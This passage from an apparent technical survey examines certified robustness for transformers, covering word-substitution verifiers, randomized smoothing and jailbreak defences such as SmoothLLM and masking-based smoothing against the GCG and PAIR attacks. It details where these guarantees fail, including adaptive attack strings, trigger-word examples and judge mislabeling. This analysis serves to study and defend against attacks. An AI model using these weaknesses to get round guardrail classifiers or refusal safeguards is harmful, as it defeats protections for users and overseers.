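A sound relaxation can still give a false certificate if the solver is inexact. Conic solvers stop close to the optimum, so the number they return may be slightly too small. In a preliminary run on artificial heads, Ataei found 230 of 60,154 cases in which the solver's answer was below an output that the relaxation allowed, by up to 0.00066.

The repair uses duality. To bound a maximum, one can add a nonnegative multiple of any constraint that has the form "this expression is at least zero", because the addition never lowers the objective at an allowed point. Suppose the problem is to maximize $x$ subject to $1-x\ge0$, and $x$ is known to lie between 0 and 2. The multiplier 1 gives $x+(1-x)=1$, the exact answer. If the solver returns 0.999 as the multiplier, it may also report 0.999 as the optimum, which is too small. Substituting the multiplier gives

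$$x + 0.999(1-x) = 0.999+0.001x \le 1.001,$$

which is a valid bound. Any nonnegative multiplier gives a valid bound, so the solver's errors can only loosen it. For GPT-2, the safe bound exceeded the solver's own value by a median of only $2\times10^{-7}$.

Two small gaps in the proof remain. Ataei adds a generous allowance for rounding errors when evaluating the safe bound, but doesn't prove that it is large enough. The score ranges come from a solver and are widened slightly to cover its tolerance, also without proof that this is enough. Interval arithmetic, which rounds every result outward, could close both gaps. The certificate would still apply to a head that computes in exact real arithmetic, so the rounding that Murray exploited in a deployed network would need its own bound.

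### From one head to a model

Ataei's certificates cover one head at a time and let each token vary independently. They leave out the normalization before the head, the feed-forward layers and later layers' processing of the output. In a real model, all 12 heads in a layer receive the same changed tokens. Adding the 12 certificates along one direction gives a sound bound on the heads' joint output, but the bound can be loose because it again adds maxima that may occur at different inputs.

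Longer texts are also harder to certify, because the conic certificate needs a matrix with about 193 rows for every token the head reads. With 13 tokens, the most in these tests, the median time per program was 382 seconds. With 1,000 tokens, the matrix would have about 37 billion entries. Ataei describes a sparser version that has the same second-order guarantee and grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, but didn't measure how much looser its bounds are. The coupled bounds have not yet been extended from one head through several layers.

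## Guarantees against edits to the text

Most of the certificates so far cover small shifts of vectors, and almost none of the shifted vectors correspond to text. Someone trying to fool a text classifier edits words instead.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the size of a typical perturbation ball with the distance between tokens. They certified BERT-tiny, a small relative of BERT, against shifts in every coordinate of every token's embedding, with a radius of 0.001 or 0.002. The two closest of the model's 30,522 tokens differ by at most 0.030 in any coordinate, so these radii are 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest possible token swap. The median token's nearest neighbour is 0.106 away, and the radii are 1 to 2% of that distance. At a radius of 0.002, their method certified the model's answer for 95 of 100 sentences (with an error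 bound that comes partly from sampling), but the only text in each perturbation set is the original sentence. They say they aim at continuous perturbations, not word changes.

Larger balls don't solve the problem. A ball large enough to reach a synonym also contains every other word within that distance, which may include antonyms, because antonyms occur in similar contexts. Insertions and deletions lie outside a ball of any size, since they change the number of vectors. Deleting the first word also shifts the position of every later word.

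### Lists of replacement words

A certificate for text can cover a set of allowed word substitutions instead of a radius. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) give each word a list of up to eight close neighbours, using word vectors that keep antonyms apart. A language model then removes replacements that make the text much less plausible. The attacker may replace every word at once, so the median number of variants for an IMDB film review is $10^{31}$.

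For each position, the verifier finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of all allowed words, and then it propagates interval bounds through the network. Because it never lists the variants, the work at the input grows with the total length of the word lists, not with the number of combinations.

The box also contains points that belong to no word, which loosens the bounds. Suppose a word has the vector $(0,0)$, its only replacement has $(1,1)$, and the next layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first. Both words give 0, but the box allows anything from $-1$ to $1$. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) instead uses a simplex, which contains only weighted averages of the allowed inputs. A linear function takes its largest and smallest values at the corners of a simplex, so the only possible output in this example is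 0. Jia and colleagues get a similar benefit by passing every candidate word through a learned layer and then drawing the box around the results. Without this step, none of their convolutional networks exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set.

They also trained the networks to keep the interval bounds small. The table compares this training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training texts. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the attention model for it compares the words of the two sentences. The true accuracy against all allowed replacements lies between the figures in the last two columns.

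| Model and task | Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, IMDB | Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | Data augmentation | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | Interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| Attention model, SNLI | Ordinary | 1.4% | 40.3% |
| Attention model, SNLI | Interval bounds | 72.4% | 73.7% |

Almost no gap remains for the networks trained on the bounds. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours. Training on the bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

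None of these models is a transformer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied interval bounds to BERT, but the bounds grow exponentially with depth, so they gave no usable certificate. Ataei's exact method for listed replacements covers only a single attention head.

The lists also limit the guarantee, because about half of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary have no neighbours and the certificate covers no changes to them. Giving all neighbouring words the same vector would not work either. Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours would merge 19,122 words into one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

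### Inserted and deleted words

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2024) presents ARC-Tran, a verifier for edits that change a text's length. The user writes rules for the allowed edits and limits how often each rule may apply. If one rule deletes a single "to" or "the", and another replaces a single "movie" with "film" or "movies", the phrase "to the movie" has nine variants.

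ARC-Tran works through the text from left to right. It keeps one box for each combination of position in the edited text, position in the original, and number of edits made so far. Each box contains every state the model could be in at that point. Many variants of the text share a box, so the number of boxes grows far more slowly than the number of variants.

Position encodings complicate this because they are part of each token's input vector. If an edit deletes "to", "the" moves from the second position to the first. ARC-Tran therefore stores the vectors for tokens and positions separately and adds them only once the token's final position is determined.

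Attention is a bigger obstacle because it reads all earlier tokens, so the state would have to include the whole history. Boxes around histories lose track of how many edits have happened. Suppose the text is "A B" and one letter may become lower-case. A box that contains both "a B" and "A b" also contains "a b", which has two edits. ARC-Tran avoids this by computing attention as a running average. If token $i$ has score $s_i$ and value $v_i$, then

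$$f_i = f_{i-1} + \sigma(s_i-g_{i-1})\,(v_i-f_{i-1}), \qquad g_i = \log\!\big(e^{g_{i-1}}+e^{s_i}\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $f_1 = v_1$ and $g_1 = s_1$. Here $g_i$ is the logarithm of the total weight so far, and the last $f_i$ is exactly the usual attention output. With equal scores and the values 2, 4 and 6, the running average goes from 2 to 3 to 4. Each step needs only the previous $f$ and $g$, so the verifier no longer has to store the history.

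The rewriting covers only one layer, because in a second layer every key and value would already depend on all earlier edits. The tested classifier has one layer, two heads and no layer normalization. The allowed edits were duplicating up to two words and replacing up to two words with synonyms. The method can also handle deletions, but the experiments did not include them.

On short film reviews, the classifier trained with ARC-Tran's bounds was 79.2% accurate on unaltered text and had a certified accuracy of 64.8%. The edit sets were small enough to run the model on every variant, which gave an exact robust accuracy of 72.7%. For an ordinarily trained classifier, the certified accuracy was 9.1% and the exact robust accuracy was 63.3%, so the bounds failed to certify most of that model's robustness. For edit sets this small, checking every variant gives a tighter proof than the bounds do.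 The bounds are useful when there are too many variants to check, or during training, when the check would have to be repeated many times. Methods that randomly delete or mask tokens can handle much larger models because they don't need to analyze the model's internals.

### How much one word can matter in a long text

Each of these certificates covers only one text. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves a bound that covers every text of a given length. Under this bound, replacing one word of a long text can change the output only slightly, because attention spreads over many tokens.

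Suppose a head attends to $n$ tokens and all scores lie between $-A$ and $A$. A token gets the most attention when its own score is $A$ and all the others are $-A$, so its weight is at most

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+(n-1)e^{-A}} = \frac{e^{2A}}{e^{2A}+n-1} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n}.$$

With $n=1{,}000$ and $A=1$, this is the same 0.7% as in the transformers of Newhouse and colleagues. With $A=5$, the last expression is 22, which is vacuous because a weight can't exceed 1, and the tighter middle expression still allows a weight of up to 96%. A text would need about 2.2 million tokens for the bound at $A=5$ to fall to 1%.

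The bound on the weight also limits the head's output. Suppose someone replaces one token, and the head reads from a different position. Let $w$ and $v$ be the replaced token's weight and value before the change, and $w'$ and $v'$ those after it. The other tokens keep their scores, so their weighted average $m$ stays the same. The output moves from $(1-w)m+wv$ to $(1-w')m+w'v'$, a change of

$$w'(v'-m)-w(v-m).$$

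If no value vector is longer than $F$, this change has length at most $4Fe^{2A}/n$. For 1,000 tokens, $A=1$ and $F=1$, the change is at most 0.03, whichever word replaces the original. Ten replacements move the output by at most 0.3. Hahn's written proof keeps the attention weights fixed when the word changes, so it omits the shift in attention that this calculation includes.

In later layers, the residual stream may differ by a large amount at the edited position, but at every other position it differs only by an amount proportional to $1/n$. The edited position still gets at most $e^{2A}/n$ of the attention, and the other positions' values and scores change by amounts proportional to $1/n$, so they change the output only by that order. The bound therefore stays proportional to $1/n$ through any fixed number of layers, provided that the weights and embeddings are bounded, the other parts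 of each layer are Lipschitz, and the answer is read from a position other than the edited one. With a causal mask, early positions attend to few tokens and so dilute the edit less, and the bound grows by a factor of about $\log n$ for each layer after the first.

The constants grow exponentially with depth. For 12 layers with 12 heads each, $A=1$ and a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the feed-forward part, Hahn's formula gives a bound smaller than the original change in the embedding only for texts of more than $10^{43}$ tokens. Real scores can also be much larger than 1. Castin and colleagues' figures for trained BERT and GPT-2 imply that tokens of ordinary size could produce scores of 100 or more. At $A=100$, even the bound for a single head is smaller than the original change only for texts of more than about $10^{87}$ tokens.

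Hahn used the bound to show a limit of transformers on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any one bit changes the correct answer, but one bit can barely move the output for a long string, so the model's confidence must fall toward chance as the string grows. The model can still answer correctly with low confidence, however. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a two-layer transformer that solves parity at every length. In one version, at $n = 1{,}000$, the final logit is about $\pm 0.0000015$, so flipping a bit moves it by only about $0.000003$ but always changes the decision. Dilution therefore certifies a decision only if the logit is farther from zero than the edit could move it.

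Layer normalization can remove the limit on confidence. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that leaves the residual stream with the original logit $s$, its negative $-s$, and zeros elsewhere. Normalization without the constant $\epsilon$ rescales the two nonzero entries to $\sqrt{d/2}$ and $-\sqrt{d/2}$ in some order, however small $s$ was. Changing one bit can then change the output by a large amount at any input length. The proof of the dilution bound fails here because normalization without $\epsilon$ isn't Lipschitz. With a positive $\epsilon$ the bound holds, though with a large constant. In their tests with a positive $\epsilon$, the model was more confident than without normalization, but its confidence still fell as strings got longer.

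Dilution can also hurt performance. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report the first bit of a string. Models trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than chance on 1,000-bit strings, and their attention to the first bit had become diluted. Multiplying all attention scores by $\log n$ fixed this. The scaling also changes the bound on one token's attention to $n^{2A-1}$, which does not shrink as $n$ grows if $A$ is at least $\tfrac12$.

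### A toxicity classifier certified from end to end

A toxicity classifier should flag an abusive comment even if its author swaps one insult for another. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) first train an embedding that places listed toxic words close together, then train a transformer on top of it. For each sentence, a zonotope verifier finds the largest radius within which all the word embeddings can move without changing the classifier's answer. If every word's listed neighbours lie within that radius, no combination of replacements with those neighbours can change the answer.

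The proof covers the whole classifier, but the classifier is tiny, with three blocks and eight numbers per token. It reached 95% test accuracy, and Chen and colleagues certified 25 of 50 sentences. They left out BERT because verifying it was intractable. On a related task, predicting salaries, they certified 90% of sentences against changes to gendered words for a model with eight blocks but only 12% for one with ten, although both models were 88% accurate. The deeper model may be more biased, or its bounds may just be looser.

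Most of the certified radii for toxicity lie between 0.003 and 0.006, while the embedding's coordinates range from about $-0.84$ to $0.87$. Balls this small contain other words only because training moved the words together, often to within 0.004 of each other. The transformer receives nearly the same vector for all of them, so much of the robustness comes from the embedding. This is a drawback when the wrong words end up together. The neighbours of toxic terms include word fragments and ordinary words such as "monkey", and the certificate requires the same answer for those too.

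The region also doesn't contain every toxic text. Chen and colleagues say their word lists are not exhaustive. They suggest that a certified model would catch a deliberately misspelled insult, but this holds only if the misspelling's vector lies inside the ball. A tokenizer usually splits an unknown spelling into several fragments. If these fragments take up extra positions, the new text is outside the perturbation set. If the model instead averages them into one vector, the average is not guaranteed to lie within the radius.

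### Guardrails and regions of harmful prompts

Guardrail classifiers screen the prompts or answers of a language model for harmful content. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, analysed three that they had trained themselves, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They avoid bounds on the transformer by proving something only about the last step, which turns the final activation vector $x$ into the score $\sigma(w^\top x+b)$. Their region is a box around the activations of known toxic prompts, rotated to fit them closely. If coordinate $i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the smallest value inside the sigmoid is

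$$\sum_i \min(w_il_i,\;w_iu_i)+b.$$

For example, let $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$, with the first coordinate between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1. The minimum of $w\cdot x+b$ is $2-1=1$, so the lowest score in the box is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(1)\approx 0.73$. This calculation is exact and fast at any model size because it uses only the last layer. It does not establish which texts produce activations inside the box.

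Every box failed the test for all three models at both thresholds. A failure means that some point in the box scores too low, but that point need not correspond to any text. The single box around all 10,000 toxic prompts was certain to fail because some of those prompts already scored between 0.002 and 0.070. Running the classifier on the prompts reveals the same failures and shows which texts cause them.

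Even a successful proof would have left most toxic prompts uncovered in Llama, the largest model. A box built from 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23% of the toxic prompts held out for testing, and using several smaller boxes raised this to at most 28%. GPT-2's single box contained 83%, but it also contained a large share of the harmless prompts, which a certified classifier would have to flag too.

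Kezins and colleagues also fitted Gaussian distributions to the toxic activations and calculated how much of each distribution scores above the threshold. The results were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These probabilities under the fitted distributions differ from the detection rates on actual prompts. At the same thresholds, the classifiers caught 85 of 100 toxic test prompts for GPT-2, all 100 for Llama and 86 for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raises its calculated figure to 100%, but the classifier then flags 59 of 100 harmless prompts. An attacker can also search for prompts that score low.

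## Randomized smoothing and its guarantees for language models

Most of the certificates so far come from analysing a network's layers, which gets harder as the network grows. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis by certifying a separate smoothed model, which returns the base model's most frequent answer over many randomly altered copies of the input. The added randomness makes the smoothed model stable, regardless of how the base model behaves.

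### The smoothing theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result for image classifiers. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input $x$. Suppose the base model returns class $c$ on noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p$, where $p > \tfrac12$. Then the smoothed model returns $c$ at $x+\delta$ for every perturbation with

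$$\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The norm is Euclidean, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

The proof looks for the base model that would lose the most votes. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and all that is known about the base model is that it answers $c$ on a share $p$ of the original cloud. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, the worst case is a model that answers $c$ on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Only the coordinate along $\delta$ matters to that model, so the problem is one-dimensional, and the share of votes for $c$ falls from $p$ to

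$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This share stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below the certified radius, and no other base model loses more votes.

Because the worst-case model exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone. A particular smoothed transformer may be stable at much larger distances from $x$, but we can't determine this from the votes at $x$.

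Smoothing also provides a Lipschitz constant, which dot-product attention lacks. Cohen and colleagues cite later work proving that $\Phi^{-1}$ of the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any base model, or at most 2 when $\sigma = 0.5$.

### How the number of samples caps the radius

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the user runs the network on $n$ noisy copies of the input and calculates a lower confidence bound on $p$. If all $n$ copies get the same answer, the bound at confidence $1-\alpha$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, because with any smaller $p$, the probability of all $n$ copies getting that answer would be below $\alpha$.

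If all 1,000 sampled copies agree, then at 99.9% confidence $p$ is $0.001^{1/1000} \approx 0.993$ and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.46. For $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives a certified radius of about 1.23. Class $c$ keeps at least 93% of the votes under a perturbation of size 0.5 and at least 68% under one of size 1. If ten of the 1,000 copies had disagreed, $p$ would be about 0.976 and the radius about 0.99.

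| Samples, all agreeing | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius for $\sigma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

These are the largest radii possible with each number of samples. Even a model that gives the same answer to every input, and so has an infinite true radius, gets a certified radius of only 1.23 from 1,000 samples.

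### The model that gets the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues' method requires no assumptions about the base model's architecture and uses only the model's answers, so it works for networks of any size, including those available only through an API. In 2019 they certified 37% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 1, using a standard 50-layer network. The largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, reached 22.4% at that radius in 2026.

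LipNeXt's guarantee is deterministic, though, and takes far less computation per image. Hu and colleagues, who built LipNeXt, argue that even a false certificate rate below 0.1% rules out smoothing where security is critical. That seems too strict as a general rule, since users can choose a smaller $\alpha$. With 1,000 agreeing samples, lowering $\alpha$ from $0.001$ to $10^{-6}$ only reduces the radius from 1.23 to about 1.10.

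A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies to the smoothed model, not the transformer inside it. Suppose this base model answers correctly except when the first number of its input is exactly zero. Gaussian noise almost never produces an exact zero, so the smoothed model is correct everywhere. But the base model is wrong on inputs that start with zero, even without a perturbation. Someone who certifies the smoothed model and then deploys the base model has no guarantee.

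The smoothed model runs the base model many times for each prediction, and more times for each certificate. On ImageNet, certifying one image with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds. With only 100 samples, the vote was sometimes too close to decide, and the smoothed model abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can cause abstentions by moving an input almost as far as the certified radius, where the majority is still correct but may be so narrow that the model usually abstains.

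### Noise, accuracy and dimension

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of about 194, compared with a certified radius of 1.23. Smoothing can still work because random noise is spread over many directions, and its typical size along any one fixed direction is only 0.5.

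The base model still has to recognize the image through this noise. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images, and the smoothed models' accuracy on unaltered images was 67% for $\sigma=0.25$, 57% for $\sigma=0.5$ and 44% for $\sigma=1$. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), replaces most of the sampling with calculations on the model's output probabilities. Its method needs no training on noise and reduces the computation per image nearly tenfold.

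The Euclidean radius $R$ does not depend on the input's dimension $d$, but the radius it guarantees in a $q$-norm with $q>2$ is $R/d^{1/2-1/q}$, which shrinks as $d$ grows. If every coordinate changes at once, the guarantee covers changes of up to $R/\sqrt d$ in each. For $R = 1.23$, this is 0.044 for a single embedding of 768 numbers and 0.0014 for a text of 1,000 such embeddings. A sharper analysis of Gaussian noise can't improve these figures, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the perturbations certifiable from $p$ alone form exactly a Euclidean ball.

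More noise would give a larger radius if the model stayed accurate under it. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images stay recognizable under more noise per pixel than low-resolution ones. It isn't clear that longer texts tolerate more noise per embedding, since one word can decide what a sentence means.

### Hiding words instead of adding noise

For text, smoothing can hide words at random. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed the argument for images, and *CluCERT* restates it for text. From a text of $n$ words, each copy keeps $s$ words chosen at random and masks the rest. If an attacker has replaced $d$ words, a copy contains none of them with probability

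$$\rho = \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

Such a copy is identical to the copy that the same mask would produce from the original text, so the base model gives the same answer. At most a share $1-\rho$ of the votes can change. With two possible answers, the majority survives if

$$p-(1-\rho) > \tfrac12.$$

With more than two answers, a sufficient condition is that the winner's lead over each rival exceeds $2(1-\rho)$.

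For one replaced word, $1-\rho$ is $s/n$, the share of words kept. Since $p$ can't exceed 1, the method can't certify anything when it keeps half the words or more. The table applies the two-answer condition to a text of 100 words, with 1,000 agreeing samples and 99.9% confidence.

| Words kept | Votes that one replaced word can change | Replaced words certified |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0 |
| 30 | 30% | 1 |
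| 20 | 20% | 3 |
| 10 | 10% | 6 |
| 5 | 5% | 12 |

The guarantee covers any base model and any replacement words, not just listed synonyms. But the base model has to answer correctly almost every time when it is given only a tenth of the text. The count of replaced words also compares texts position by position, so inserting one word at the start can count as replacing the whole text.

*SMSR* (2026) applies the same argument to AI agents that store notes between sessions. The attacker controls a limited number of stored notes instead of a limited number of words.

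### Certified semantic smoothing

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, applied random masking to Llama-3-8B to keep it refusing harmful requests after an attacker edits them. They never masked the system prompt or chat template. They hid a random part of the user's text by preventing later tokens from attending to it, which left the remaining tokens at their original positions. They also fine-tuned the model to judge prompts from fragments, and used 100,000 samples per certificate.

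With 70% of the tokens kept, the paper reports an average certified radius of at least 14.6 replaced tokens under two of the three attacks tested. But the counting argument cannot certify even one edit when the model sees half the text or more. The discrepancy comes from an error in the theorem, which requires a lead of $1-2\rho$, while its proof gives $2-2\rho$. With 70% kept and one edit, $\rho$ is 0.3, so the theorem requires a lead of 0.4. The correct requirement is 1.4, which is impossible.

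An example from the same paper shows that the error matters. Suppose the base model refuses every request unless the request contains a certain trigger word. Every copy of the original prompt is refused, so the lead is 1 and the stated condition holds. If the attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% of the copies contain it, and the majority response changes to compliance.

The next table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radius that the correct condition allows for a prompt of any length. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

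| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

For the 70% setting, another table in the paper gives the accuracy on ordinary tasks as 94.1%, so it is unclear how much the defence reduces accuracy there. In the attack tests, which don't depend on the theorem, an automated attack called GCG succeeded 84.2% of the time against the undefended model and 1.2% of the time against the defended one, which is evidence about GCG but not a certificate of robustness.

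### Replacing hidden words with synonyms

Models often make mistakes on texts full of masks, so *CluCERT* replaces the masked words with synonyms. To choose which words to mask, it has a language model select the most important ones, then picks some of those at random. It groups the resulting sentences by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes the majority answer. The base model was GPT-3.5, which Wang and colleagues could access only through an API.

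| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | Maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, masks left in place | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise, a language model fills the masks | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| *CluCERT* without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| *CluCERT* | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The figures are average radii, measured in replaced words, from 1,000 samples per text at 95% confidence. *CluCERT* was also about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, because looking up synonyms takes less computation than generating words.

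However, its radii aren't certificates. The counting argument requires that a hidden word have no effect on the copy, but the synonyms are derived from the hidden words. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad" and the mask hides "bad", the copy gets a synonym of "bad". An edited word can therefore influence every copy, so the bound on the number of changed votes no longer applies.

The calculation also replaces a worst case with an estimate. Wang and colleagues multiply $1-\rho$ by a factor $\gamma$, the largest possible chance that the answer changes when a copy contains an edited word. They approximate $\gamma$ by the majority probability $p$, which assumes that the model's answer on the original text is about equally reliable whichever words a copy keeps. This assumption can fail because an attacker can choose to replace the most informative words. Suppose each copy keeps three of ten words,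 and the model is right on 75% of copies, including every copy that keeps "good". For one edit, the formula leaves $0.75 - 0.75\times0.3 = 0.525$ of the votes, enough for a certificate. But replacing "good" can change all 30% of the votes that depend on it, which leaves 0.45, less than a majority.

In tests on film reviews with Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, two word- and spelling-based attacks still succeeded 41.3% and 31.2% of the time. These rates were lower than with both older methods, but such a defence is still far from preventing attacks in general.

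### Turning free text into a vote

Smoothing needs a small number of possible answers, but a language model can phrase a refusal in many ways. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore use a second model, the judge, to label each response as harmful or harmless, and take the vote over these labels.

They tested LLaVA 1.6, a model that reads images and text, on harmful requests accompanied by an image. Earlier work had shown that an altered image can make such a model comply. They added Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$ to the image, kept the text fixed, and used Gemma 2 9B as the judge. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies directly because the perturbation is a change in pixel values, but the certificate does not cover changes to the text.

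With 100 samples, the average radius was about 60% of the average with 1,000 samples and half the average with 10,000. These ratios are close to those in the table of maximum radii above. Certification on four A100 GPUs took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000. For some requests, the model gave mostly harmful answers to noisy images, so there was no safe majority to certify.

Seferis and colleagues also prove a correction for a judge that makes mistakes. If the judge mislabels a share $e$ of responses of either kind, and labels a share $q$ as harmless, the true share is

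$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

When $q$ is above one half and $e$ is below it, $p$ is at least $q$, so they conclude that users can ignore the judge's errors. This conclusion depends on the judge mislabeling harmless and harmful responses at the same rate. Suppose 40% of responses are harmless and the judge labels all of them correctly, but it also labels 40% of the harmful ones as harmless. It then labels 64% of all responses as harmless, although 60% are harmful.

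The smoothing theorem remains valid because the model and the judge together count as one base model. Within the radius, the majority label stays "harmless", but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the judge's label is correct. Seferis and colleagues describe the radius as a bound for the original vision-language model, but it applies only to the smoothed combination of model and judge.

### SmoothLLM's certificate

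*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar vote against jailbreaks, prompts that make a model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, at randomly chosen positions. A judge then labels the responses, and SmoothLLM returns one that agrees with the majority. With more than six copies and random character swaps, the GCG attack's success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both.

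The masking bound would give no guarantee for this defence at typical settings, because if each copy changes 10% of the characters, an edited character survives in 90% of the copies. Robey and colleagues therefore divide the prompt into a harmful request followed by an attack string, and assume that the attack fails if and only if at least $k$ characters of that string change. They call such a string $k$-unstable.

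In a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character attack string, changing 24 characters at random alters ten characters of the attack string on average, and at least eight in about 86% of copies. If $k=8$, each copy is therefore safe with a probability of about 86%, ignoring the small chance that a random character equals the one it replaces. With ten copies, SmoothLLM returns a safe response about 99.9% of the time.

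Read literally, the assumption is almost impossible to satisfy, because it requires every string of the same length that differs from the attack string in at least $k$ places to fail, including strings that an attacker has optimized. If two attack strings of equal length both work and differ in at least $k$ characters, neither is $k$-unstable. The defence needs only that *random* changes usually make the attack fail.

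The definition also leaves the harmful request unchanged, while SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt. The calculation therefore assumes that changes to the request never help the attack. Many attacks also have no string separate from the request. Against PAIR, which produces attack prompts in ordinary language, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such defences, notes that the certificate does not cover attacks that don't fit its premise. The audit makes the same point about Erase-and-Check, whose guarantee requires the attack to be a block of limited length at the end of the prompt.

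Without the premise, the votes still provide evidence about the one prompt that the model received, but not about a perturbation set. *Breaking the Assumptions* calculates that a result for that prompt at the usual 95% confidence level requires at least six copies in near-unanimous agreement.

The judge can also distort the measurements. When SmoothLLM changed 20% of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Some judges count this reply as a successful jailbreak because it isn't a standard refusal. Heavy changes also make the model less useful. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

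### A premise fitted to observed attacks

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters, survive random changes. The success rate doesn't drop to zero at some $k$. For GCG on Llama 2 with random character swaps, they fitted the curve

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013,$$

where $k$ is the number of changed characters. When the changes form one continuous block, the fitted curve levels off at 4.3% instead of 1.3%.

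They therefore replace the strict assumption with a probabilistic one, that the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters of the attack string have changed. This version also accounts for changes to the rest of the prompt. In the example with 240 characters, setting $\varepsilon = 0.05$ lowers the safe share of copies from 86% to at least 82%, and ten copies give a safe response at least 99.6% of the time.

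The 99.6% follows from the rate by proof, but the rate is an estimate from past attacks, and the analysis assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. Kumarappan and Mehrotra themselves warn that the fitted curves may not carry over to other models and attacks.

Even if future attacks resemble past ones, the theorem requires a limit on the success rate for each attack string, and the fitted curve gives only an average over many. Suppose 95% of attack strings always fail after eight changes and the other 5% always succeed. The average success rate is then 5%, as required, but SmoothLLM stops at most 95% of attacks, not 99.6%. Using more copies doesn't help, because voting only reduces failures that vary randomly from copy to copy, and these strings succeed on every copy.

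Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that repairs each altered prompt, for example by paraphrasing it, before the model answers. Their theorem covers only the vote. If each copy gets a refusal with probability at least

$$\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac1\varepsilon},$$

the majority refuses with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. For ten copies and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the formula requires a refusal rate of 89%. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but an exact calculation shows that 70% is enough.

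To connect this rate to the defence, they assume that the rate grows at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that the defence alters. They call the growth rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant sets an upper limit on growth, and they need a lower limit. No property of the model guarantees that lower limit for untried attacks.

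## What can be proved about interventions on internal activations

Most of the perturbations discussed so far reach a transformer through its input. Researchers and developers also change activations directly while a model runs, either to control its behaviour or to find out what its parts do. Such an intervention adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the residual stream $h$ at one layer.

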